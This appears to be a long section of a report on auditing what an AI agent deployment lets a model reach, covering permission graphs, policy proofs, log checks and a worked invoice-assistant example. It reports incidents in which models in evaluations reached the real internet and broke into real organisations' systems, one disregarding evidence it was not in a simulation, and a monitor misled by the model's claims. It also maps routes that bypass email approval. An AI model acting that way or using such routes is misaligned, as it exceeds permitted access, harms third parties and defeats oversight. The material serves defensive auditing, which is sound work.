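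A second scanner, which also examined skills one at a time, labelled every skill safe in 13.7% of the combinations. In the rest, it would have flagged at least one skill, but not the danger of installing the skills together. Microsoft likewise advises companies to analyse an agent's combined permissions, because roles that are each reasonable can together allow a harmful chain of actions.

### Permission and authority

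In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's *permissions* from its *authority*, which people often confuse. Permissions determine what the program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. A model's reach is its authority in this sense. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission to.

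Bob's authority depends partly on how Alice behaves, which nobody can predict in general. Miller and Shapiro note that an analyst can still calculate a limit on that authority from the arrangement of permissions alone, by assuming that everyone passes on whatever they can. If no chain of permitted steps connects Bob to the file, he cannot get its contents by permitted means, whatever Alice does. Otherwise the answer is "maybe", though knowing how a component behaves can change it to "no", for example if Alice is a program that never forwards text.

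This suits a lack-of-opportunity claim well because the auditor assumes the model may take any permitted step and works out where those steps lead, without having to predict what the model will do.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes what can happen when a program has more authority than the person using it. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

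The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the user and the licence, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when someone added the licence. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, which in computer security means an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

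The invoice assistant is also a deputy. It uses the service account's permissions to act on clerks' requests, and it may also follow instructions in suppliers' emails. In either case, the file store receives a valid request that identifies only the service account.

### Turning the inventory into a graph

To calculate the model's reach, the auditor can convert the inventory into a graph:

1. Draw a node for the model and for each tool, credential, data store, service and person, and one for the world outside the company.
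2. Draw an edge for each permitted step, such as "a program in the container can read this token", and label it with the inventory entry that supports it.
3. Mark any condition on the edge, such as an approval, and the component that enforces it.
4. Starting from the model, mark everything it can reach in one step, then everything it can reach from there, and continue until nothing new appears.

Some steps need several things at once. For example, a program needs both a token and a network connection to use a mail service. The calculation therefore works with sets. If *R*₀ is what the model has at the start, then

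*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*x* : a permitted step produces *x* from things that are all in *R*ₖ}

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing to the set. The set never shrinks, so a graph with *n* nodes needs at most *n* rounds. Assuming the model never loses anything may overstate its reach, but that error produces a "maybe" rather than a false "no".

The graph has to represent the movement of information as well as access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one showing who has delegated authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can go. A tool appears in both, since the agent needs authority to call it and its output may contain text from a stranger. The review proposes that the system check both graphs when the agent calls a tool, the first to establish what authority is available and the second to establish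 whether the content that prompted the call is entitled to use that authority.

Policy F-2 concerns where finance data can go, so the auditor mainly needs the information graph. The auditor deletes every edge that requires an employee to approve the recipient and the content, then checks whether finance data can still leave the company. If it can, the configuration doesn't meet F-2.

### The invoice assistant's three routes out

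The network entries already showed two leaks: unrestricted name lookups from the container and the harness's connection to the model developer. Suppose the company dealt with both before finalizing configuration 14, by limiting lookups to internal names and adding the developer to F-2 as an approved recipient. Of the listed tools, only `send_mail` now appears to send anything out, and it needs approval.

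To draw the edges, the auditor asks the platform team what a program in the container can read and connect to. The firewall entry, "no direct connections", is accurate, but the container's host runs a relay that lets programs load invoices from the file store and also accepts requests to the company's mail service. The container holds the service account's token so that programs can use the relay. The auditor also reads the manuals for the three domains that `fetch_url` can contact. One domain is a supplier portal that accepts uploads, including short documents encoded in a request's URL.

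The calculation then proceeds as follows.

| Round | What the model can now reach | What the step needs | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance data | `read_mail` or `search_files` | No |
| 1 | Programs running in the container | `run_python` | No |
| 2 | **Finance data in an outsider's mailbox** | Finance data and `send_mail` | Yes |
| 2 | **Finance data on the supplier portal** | Finance data and `fetch_url` | No |
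| 2 | The service account's token | A program in the container | No |
| 2 | A connection to the mail service | A program in the container and the relay | No |
| 3 | **Finance data in an outsider's mailbox** | Finance data, the token and the connection | No |

The three rows in bold are routes out of the company, and two of them need no approval. On the third-round route, a program sends the email itself. The harness holds messages only when the model calls `send_mail`, but the mail service accepts any request with a valid token whose scope includes sending. The inventory already listed that scope, but it looked harmless when `send_mail` seemed to be the only way to use it.

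Either of these two routes contradicts the company's claim about F-2, even if the assistant has never used it.

The graph also helps the company choose a repair. The third-round route depends on the token, its scope and the relay, so removing any one of them closes it. The company could give the container a separate token that can only read invoices. It could also move the approval check from the harness to the mail service, which would cover every route that ends there, including any the auditor missed. The portal needs its own repair, such as replacing `fetch_url` with a tool that can request only a fixed set of addresses. After each change, the auditor should rerun the calculation, because the repair may have added new edges.

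### How far software can draw the graph

An auditor can draw the assistant's graph by hand, but a company with hundreds of agents needs software. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds graphs from an agent program's source code. One of its queries lists the prompts, models, tools and memory attached to each agent. Another searches for places where text from a prompt can influence a sensitive tool. A match requires that the text can reach the agent, that the agent can call the tool, and that the agent's context can enter the tool's inputs. *AgentLens* (2026) adds known weaknesses to the nodes and treats guardrails as constraints on paths, so an analyst can check whether an attacker could satisfy or bypass each constraint.

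KnotScryer, a program by Li and colleagues, connects two skills only if the second accepts the type of data that the first produces, and the agent can both see the first skill's output and control the second's input. The skills' own files must contain evidence that each of these conditions holds. The program then searches for paths from private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation, such as sending the data over the network.

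With the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of KnotScryer's chains worked in practice after filtering, compared with 18.2% for a method that used only the graph. Agents may therefore rarely follow most of the paths in an unfiltered graph, and the filtered list is a better basis for deciding which chains to fix first.

The discarded paths matter for a no-route claim, though. KnotScryer limits how many connections it draws from each output, and its last stage uses a language model to judge whether a chain makes sense as part of a task. A chain that fails this test may still be permitted. An empty result from such a program is a reason to worry less, but it is not reliable enough to support F-2.

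### When no algorithm can settle the question

The analysis so far assumes that the graph stays fixed. In many deployments, an agent can change the graph, for example by sharing a file or creating an account. The auditor then has to consider every arrangement of permissions that some sequence of changes could produce.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this problem using an *access matrix*. Each row represents a subject, such as a running program, and each column an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In one example, Sam creates two files and lets Joe execute one and read the other.

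| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command checks that Sam owns a file and then adds "read" to Joe's cell. A system *leaks* a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not contain it. If no sequence can, the system is *safe* for that right.

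Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it is safe. Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represent each square of the tape as a subject that owns the next one. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach that state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary protection system is safe.

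There is also a single system whose safety no algorithm can decide for all starting arrangements, so the result doesn't depend on the auditor needing one method for every possible design.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular deployment is safe, as Harrison and colleagues note. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, although they consider such systems too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the original paper's analysis of how hard that case is.

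If commands cannot create anything, the number of possible matrices is finite and an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version is complete for *polynomial space*, which means that it needs only a moderate amount of memory, but the time it takes in the worst case probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

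### Rules that keep the question easy

The *take-grant* model gives up some generality in exchange for fast answers. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out four rules for changing a graph of subjects and objects:

- **Take:** a subject with a "take" right over something can acquire any right that it holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
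- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

An algorithm can decide whether a node could ever acquire a given right, even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. It checks whether some node already holds the right and whether a suitable chain of take and grant edges connects the two nodes, which takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph.

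In this model, a take or grant edge between two active parties can carry rights in both directions if they cooperate, which an auditor could easily miss. Suppose that a planning agent may take rights from a helper agent, but the helper has no rights over the planner. The helper can create a drop box that it can take from and grant to. The planner then takes the helper's right to grant to the box and puts its own mail permission there, and the helper takes it out. Bishop calls a connected group of such parties an *island*. Each member can acquire any right that another member has, so an auditor can treat the whole island as one node.

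The take and grant rules cover the transfer of rights. Bishop uses separate rules for information, because a person can show someone a document without giving them permission to open it. If one subject can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second. The assistant's notes file connects two clerks' sessions in this way.

Ordinary systems may also be easier to check than the 1976 theorem suggests. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners can decide who else may use their files. They give an algorithm that checks safety in an early and influential scheme of this kind, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

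Li and Tripunitara also correct how Harrison and colleagues handle trusted people. The 1976 paper suggests deleting anyone who could give away a right but whom the owner trusts not to. Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted person may still be an intermediary, so the analysis should keep that person in the graph and assume only that they never start a change. An auditor who deleted a trusted IT administrator from the invoice company's graph could miss a route that passes through the administrator's account.

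These results suggest how to design a deployment that an auditor can check. Agents should not be able to write new rules about who gets access, and a company should avoid custom scripts that grant access under complicated conditions, since the auditor would have to analyse each script as a program. If agents need to create helpers, the harness can prevent a helper from receiving more permissions than its creator has. The auditor can then treat an agent and all its helpers as a single agent. This doesn't work if a helper can receive permissions from two agents, because the helper may combine them.

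The question of what a deployment permits remains decidable even if the model can write and run its own programs, because the answer depends on the container's limits and not on what each program does.

### Proving what a cloud policy allows

Each edge in the graph rests on a judgement that some service would accept a request. This can be hard to judge in a large cloud system, because a policy may contain many rules with exceptions and wildcards. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a program that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to answer such questions by logical proof.

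An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources by certain *principals*, which can be people, accounts or programs. The service refuses a request unless some statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates the policy into a formula with the same meaning:

*P* = (*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

Each *A* describes the requests that one "allow" statement covers, and each *D* does the same for a "deny" statement. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The user writes a second policy, *B*, that sets the limit on what anyone should be able to do. Zelkova passes the formula *P* ∧ ¬*B* to *SMT solvers*, programs that search for values that make a formula true. Any solution is a request that the policy *P* allows but *B* does not. If the solvers prove that no solution exists, every request that *P* allows is within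 the limit.

In one example, a university wants students to read an exam, and teaching assistants to read the exam and its answers. Someone writes a policy that lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. The policy gives students and assistants the access they need, but it also lets any member of the public read the answers. A few test requests might miss this flaw, but comparing the policy with the intended one exposes it.

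A single operator in a policy can have the same effect. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both appear to allow messages from only one source. The second checks the source only if the request specifies one, so anybody can send a message by leaving the source out.

If the invoice company's mail service used such policies, the auditor could set the limit "the service account may send mail only from the harness's network". A policy that didn't restrict where requests came from would fail, with a request from the container as the counterexample. This would confirm the last step of the third-round route, but it wouldn't reveal that the container holds the token, because that fact isn't in the policy.

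Wildcards make Zelkova's problem complete for polynomial space, the same complexity class as analyzing a protection system without creation commands. In practice, 99% of a million randomly chosen questions took less than 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown", which an auditor should not treat as evidence either way. In 2018, Zelkova gave users only the verdict, and its developers planned to add the counterexample.

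### Several policies at once

A request may depend on several policies, and analysing each one separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role, Ace, in account 111 that requests read access to a storage folder, Photo, in account 222.

| Case | Ace's policy | Photo's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
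| A | None | Allows account 111 | Refused |
| B | Allows Ace to read Photo | None | Refused |
| C | Allows Ace to read Photo | Allows account 111 | Allowed |

In case C, Photo's policy gives access to the whole account, and the account's administrator passes it on to Ace. Photo's policy doesn't mention Ace, so Zelkova would find that this policy alone does not allow Ace's request, the same result as in case B. Ace's own policy allows the request in both cases. The separate results are the same for B and C, but AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule for combining those results could be right both times.

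Barnett and colleagues built a second program that models how access passes from one principal to another and uses Zelkova to analyze the individual policies. They compared it with AWS's authorization software on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and it gave the wrong answer in two unusual cases. An auditor who relied on that documentation alone could have made the same mistakes. AWS has since changed the documentation.

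AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool requests against policies kept outside the agent's code. When a developer attaches policies to the gateway, AWS analyses their combined effect and rejects a set that contains certain errors. According to AWS, its software can also flag policies that are too permissive or that contain conditions no request could meet.

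This establishes which tool requests the gateway will accept, but the auditor still needs the graph to work out what a series of accepted requests can achieve, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it. The proofs serve as evidence for individual edges in the graph.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a policy assumes that the software enforcing it works as modelled. Barnett and colleagues' tests are good evidence of this for AWS, but they provide none for the invoice company's harness or container. A fault in the container could let a program reach the host, which would add edges that appear in no policy. Whether a particular model could find and exploit such a fault is a question about its capability. Miller and Shapiro's analysis also excludes *covert channels*, where programs communicate through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of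 their actions.

A different problem is that the calculation can miss routes that depend on undocumented functions. The auditor found the portal's upload function because the manual described it. If the manual had left it out, the graph would have had no edge for it, and even a careful calculation would have missed the route.

People can also change the permissions. Stix and colleagues expect future systems to use persuasion, but persuading someone may not take much skill. Even the current assistant could draft a plausible message to IT asking for access to another folder. A solver's proof that the service account cannot open that folder today does not rule out an administrator granting the request.

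The auditor can run the calculation twice, first with edges only for the assistant's present permissions, then with an added edge for everything an administrator could grant. The first run shows what the assistant can do now. The second adds the mailboxes and folders it could reach if someone agreed to open them, and the auditor can list beside each one the person who would have to agree. The second run would be less useful on its own, because it would put almost the whole company within the assistant's reach.

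## Testing the record against the running system

Every entry in the invoice assistant's inventory so far comes from a document, an export or somebody's answer. The relay on the container's host, for example, is listed only because the platform team mentioned it. The auditor now has to check whether the entries match the running system, starting with those that would change the verdict on F-2 if they were wrong.

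### Five ways to check an entry

Suppose the inventory contains the entry "programs in the `run_python` container cannot connect to the internet". The auditor could check it in five ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's statement | What the operator believes or intends | Whether the system matches |
| The configuration file | The rule somebody wrote, including for destinations nobody has tried | Whether the running system uses that file, or whether something overrides it |
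| A direct probe from inside the container | Whether a particular connection succeeds now | Routes, machines and times that nobody tested |
| A record kept by a component the agent does not control | What passed through that component over a period | Traffic that took another path; permissions the agent never used |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular machine loaded | Whether that software is safe, or what the surrounding network allows |

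The checks are ordered by how much has to go wrong before a false entry passes. One engineer's mistake can make a statement false, but a gateway's log is unreliable only if the gateway is faulty or traffic can bypass it. But the stronger checks often cover less. A firewall's settings apply to every address on the internet, while a probe tests only the addresses the auditor tries. The auditor still needs the configuration to decide what to probe.

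An operator's statement can be true and still mislead. According to documentation from E2B, a company that supplies sandboxes for agents, its sandboxes isolate an agent from the user's machine but can reach the open internet by default. An auditor would therefore be wrong to record "no network access" because an operator truthfully said "it runs in a sandbox."

A configuration file is more precise, but the production system may not match it. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent whose code includes an approval step that a setting switches off in production. The auditor can reduce this risk by exporting the settings from the running component instead of reading the copy in the code repository.

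As a probe, the auditor could run a short program inside the container to try to contact a server the auditor controls. If the request arrives, the entry is false. If it doesn't arrive, the server may have been offline, so the auditor should send the same request from a machine that has internet access. A failed request also tests only one route. The auditor should try name lookups, the relay and both versions of internet addressing (IPv4 and IPv6), because a firewall may block one version and leave the other open.

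### How AgentStripes grades evidence

AgentStripes, the maturity model by Naik and colleagues, gives each safeguard two separate grades. A rating from 0 to 3 describes how good the safeguard is, and an evidence level describes how the assessor knows this.

| Level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The assessor could not assess the safeguard | 0.00 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
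| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with an integrity check | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

A safeguard with rating *r* and evidence credit *e* contributes

*c* = (*r* / 3) × *e*

to the agent's score, before weighting by severity. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore earns 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate one in the code. Naik and colleagues set the credits by judgement and have not calibrated them, and they report ratings and evidence separately because the combined number can hide such differences. An auditor can do the same by giving each inventory entry its own evidence grade.

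The model also has minimum requirements that a high score cannot offset. An agent can't rise above two of the seven stripes until it has demonstrated its main safety behaviours in runs. The assessment of 30 public projects used only code and documentation, so none of them could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen projects earned one stripe, and one project earned two. The judges could not determine the level of the other 12 because they had not seen the necessary files.

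To show that a sandbox isolates code, the assessor has to write at least ten programs that the developer has not seen. The programs try to read the host's secrets, write outside the workspace or open a network connection. The assessor runs each at least five times, and the sandbox must contain every attempt. The invoice auditor could run the same kind of test in the `run_python` container.

The test has to run in the company's own deployment, though. AgentStripes grades a released version of an agent, and at E5a the assessor runs that release in a separate environment with synthetic systems, so even a perfect result would not reveal the relay on the invoice company's host. The grade also lapses when the developer publishes a new release.

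### An open path that nobody had recorded

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had relied on a false description of its own tests. Before release, the company measures a model's hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to find hidden information in a simulated network. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, built some of these simulated networks.

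Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's prompts told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Irregular's environments did have internet access, because of a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the access until July, when Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations.

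Anthropic began that review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It examined 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have accessed the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations it managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the activity.

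According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that review was incomplete because the AI agent the company used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident, earlier than any in the July report, which dated from April onwards.

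Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this search flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The July review had the same weakness as an inventory compiled from memory. It started from an incomplete list of runs that might have had access, so even a perfect reading of all 141,006 transcripts would not have uncovered the January incident.

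Because Anthropic had falsely told the models they were offline, they at first treated the real systems they encountered as part of the exercise. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Claude Mythos 5 in particular had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

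Other developers had relied on the same kind of assurance. OpenAI had also told its models in Irregular's exercises that they had no internet access, but they did. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names Meta, and Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google confirmed similar incidents with Gemini. An auditor who compared these companies' descriptions of the tests might have found that they all agreed, but the descriptions would not have been independent evidence about Irregular's network.

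The public accounts don't make fully clear which environments were open to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular notes that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, so nobody could safely infer the network settings from the type of test. It plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

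In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked what isolation properties the sandbox was intended to have and how the model obtained internet access. With a dated inventory, Meta could have answered the first question before the test started, but someone would have had to test the sandbox to find out whether it had those properties.

### Why reading a sample of runs would probably have missed it

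Suppose that an auditor had chosen 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random and read their transcripts perfectly. Each of the six runs had a 0.71% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample included at least one was therefore about

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042

or 4%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts.

One connection test in each environment would have shown the open path to the internet before any model used it. The path was part of the environment, but an incident occurred only if a model also found it and broke into something. More than six runs may have had internet access, because Anthropic counted only those in which a model entered a real organisation's systems.

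Anthropic says that in the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise. A test from the model's first machine, without those credentials, might not have reached the internet. The tester should therefore repeat the test from every machine the model can reach, using every credential it can obtain there. The graph of the model's reach lists these machines and credentials.

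If the auditor's sample had contained no incidents, the *rule of three* would give a limit on how common they might still be. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. A clean sample of 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 420 incidents among the 141,006 runs. Irregular puts the actual rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. An auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs to establish a rate below that.

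The rule applies only to independent trials, and runs in the same environment aren't independent because they share its network settings. If the 1,000 runs came from 20 environments, they would count as only about 20 trials of whether an environment is sealed, and up to 15% of such environments could still be open. The trials also have to resemble real use. Irregular's incidents usually occurred hundreds of turns into a run, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so thousands of five-minute trials would provide little evidence about such incidents.

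The isolation test in AgentStripes has a similar limit. Ten programs run five times each make 50 trials, which would give a bound of 6% if they were independent. But a container that blocks a program once will probably block it the next four times, so the repetitions add little evidence. Trying ten different routes out of the container tests isolation better than trying one route 50 times.

### What Anthropic changed for its partners

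In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. It asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to them:

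- By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox.
- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model being tested analyses the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
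- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model may look elsewhere if its target is offline.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- A monitor that has this scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is in fact open, the claim is false and may mislead the model, while the instruction still applies. But an instruction does not close the connection, so the inventory should list the network as open until a test shows otherwise.

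Testing connections before every evaluation is probably the most useful change for anyone keeping an inventory, because it would catch an open connection whatever its cause. The escape attempt can reveal flaws that an ordinary connection test would miss, such as the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models used to get out. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have missed a flaw that another model would find.

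Testers should not let the model judge the result. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. A log on a server outside the sandbox would have shown that the model had reached the real internet.

### Records kept outside the harness

A probe shows the state of a deployment at one moment, so an auditor needs a record to find out what happened between probes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that an auditor cannot rely on a log kept only by the audited party for a claim about all of an agent's actions. Operators sometimes respond by adding a hash chain, which makes later changes to the log detectable.

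*Hearsay*, the September 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that wrote false log entries. The researchers modified aider, a harness for writing software, so that it left the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 faults, because the harness had computed the chain over the false entries and nobody changed them afterwards.

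A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28. The researchers placed it at two points that the harness could not bypass. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded the processes that started and the files that changed in the sandbox. A program then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own.

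The researchers knew in advance what was false in those 28 runs, so they also tried harder tests. In one, they fixed all the comparison rules before the runs and used a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test on five log formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless condition that the rules did not yet cover for every format. An auditor who uses this method on a new harness will probably need to spend some time adjusting the rules.

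The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the harness's log was missing tool calls that the model had made. Those calls never ran, but an auditor relying on that log would not have known that the model had attempted them.

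Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Twenty people read records, some of which the researchers had altered in one place, with three readers for each record. By majority vote, they noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean records. AI readers were somewhat better at spotting alterations, but the one that caught the most, 85%, also flagged 42% of the clean records.

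Anthropic found a related problem when it tested one of its monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it. The model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. An auditor should base findings about network access on connection logs and tool results, and treat the agent's commentary as a claim to check.

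The outside log also has gaps. If a harness gives the model a false test result and writes the same result in its log, the record of model traffic will contain it too. Dai and colleagues set up this case, and the process log revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because each failed test had returned an error code. But the process log does not include the text a process produces, and a run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so neither record would show a change to that result's text.

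An operator who controls the outside log could also rewrite it. To check theirs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the log exactly. A company whose model runs on a provider's servers may be able to obtain the same kind of evidence. If the company runs the model itself, an auditor would need another party to hold a copy of the log.

The method also depends on the harness being unable to bypass the logging points. In the runs with rules fixed in advance, the researchers confined each harness to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy. An auditor who relies on a similar arrangement also has to test that restriction.

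### What hardware attestation adds

Even after all these checks, the operator could be showing the auditor one version of the software and running another. *Hardware attestation* can detect this. When a machine starts, a security component in its hardware hashes the software that the machine loads. The component signs a report of the hashes with a key that the operator should not be able to extract. The auditor supplies a fresh random number to include in the report, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report, and compares the hashes with those of the approved versions.

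The invoice company could use attestation to show that its production server loaded the harness version that contains the approval step. This would be stronger evidence than a version number in the harness's log, because a modified harness could log the same number.

The hash identifies the approved software but doesn't show what it does, so someone must examine or test that version separately. The attestation report also covers only what the hardware measured. If the machine reads its network rules from a file after starting, an administrator may be able to change them without changing the hash. The mail service and any firewall on another machine each need their own attestation.

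Attestation would have helped little in the Irregular case. It could have confirmed that each environment ran exactly the software Irregular had chosen, but the path to the internet would still have been open.

### A test plan for the invoice assistant

Suppose the company has repaired both unapproved routes. It has given the container a token that can only read invoices, moved the approval check to the mail service, and replaced `fetch_url` with a tool that can request only a fixed set of addresses. These changes create configuration 15, and the auditor can test the entries that matter most to F-2. The tests all use harmless text and addresses that the auditor controls.

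| Entry to test | Test | Result that would show the entry is false |
|---|---|---|
| The container has no route to the internet | A program tries direct connections, name lookups and the relay | The auditor's server or name server receives a request |
| The container's token cannot send mail | A program in the container submits a message to the mail service | The mail service accepts the message |
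| Every email needs approval | The assistant drafts a message and nobody approves it | The mail gateway delivers it |
| Approval covers the content | A clerk approves a message, and the tester changes the attachment before delivery | The gateway delivers the changed attachment |
| The page tool can request only fixed addresses | The assistant asks for one of those addresses with extra text at the end | The site's log contains the extra text |
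| The model provider's web search is off | The assistant tries to open a page that exists only on the auditor's server | The server receives a request from the provider |

The web search needs a separate test because it would run on the provider's computers, where a probe from the container could not detect it. The auditor should also check the harness's settings to confirm that the search is off, since the model might fail to use a tool it has.

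For the approval tests, the auditor should rely on the gateway's delivery log, not on the harness's report that it held the message. The harness might still use a copy of the approval check to stop messages that the mail service would accept, so the auditor should also submit an unapproved message directly to the mail service with the harness's token.

Each result belongs in the inventory beside the entry tested, with the date, the machine, the account and the exact request. The next auditor couldn't tell from a note such as "Network tested, no access" which connections someone had tried. These details also let the company rerun the same tests whenever it changes the configuration.

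## How this evidence differs in kind from evidence of capability

A test of a deployment and a test of a model can look alike, because both record whether an attempt worked. If the auditor's probe fails to get out of the `run_python` container, that is evidence about the container, but if a model spends a day trying to get out and fails, either the container is sound or the model lacks the skill. The company needs to know which, because it may replace the model and keep the container.

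### Five points of comparison

| Question | Lack-of-opportunity claim | Inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | How the components of one deployment are arranged | A disposition of a model, wherever it runs |
| What supports it? | Inspection of the settings and tests of the components that enforce them | Trials in which the model fails despite serious efforts to make it succeed |
| What refutes it? | One permitted route | Success that is reliable enough to matter |
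| Who holds the facts? | The deployer and its suppliers | Mainly the model's developer and testers with special access |
| Can someone make it true by design? | Often, by removing a component or closing a route | Rarely; a developer can try to train an ability out of a model but must then test for it |

Evidence about a model transfers more easily than evidence about a deployment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, so a tester can examine one and draw conclusions about the other.

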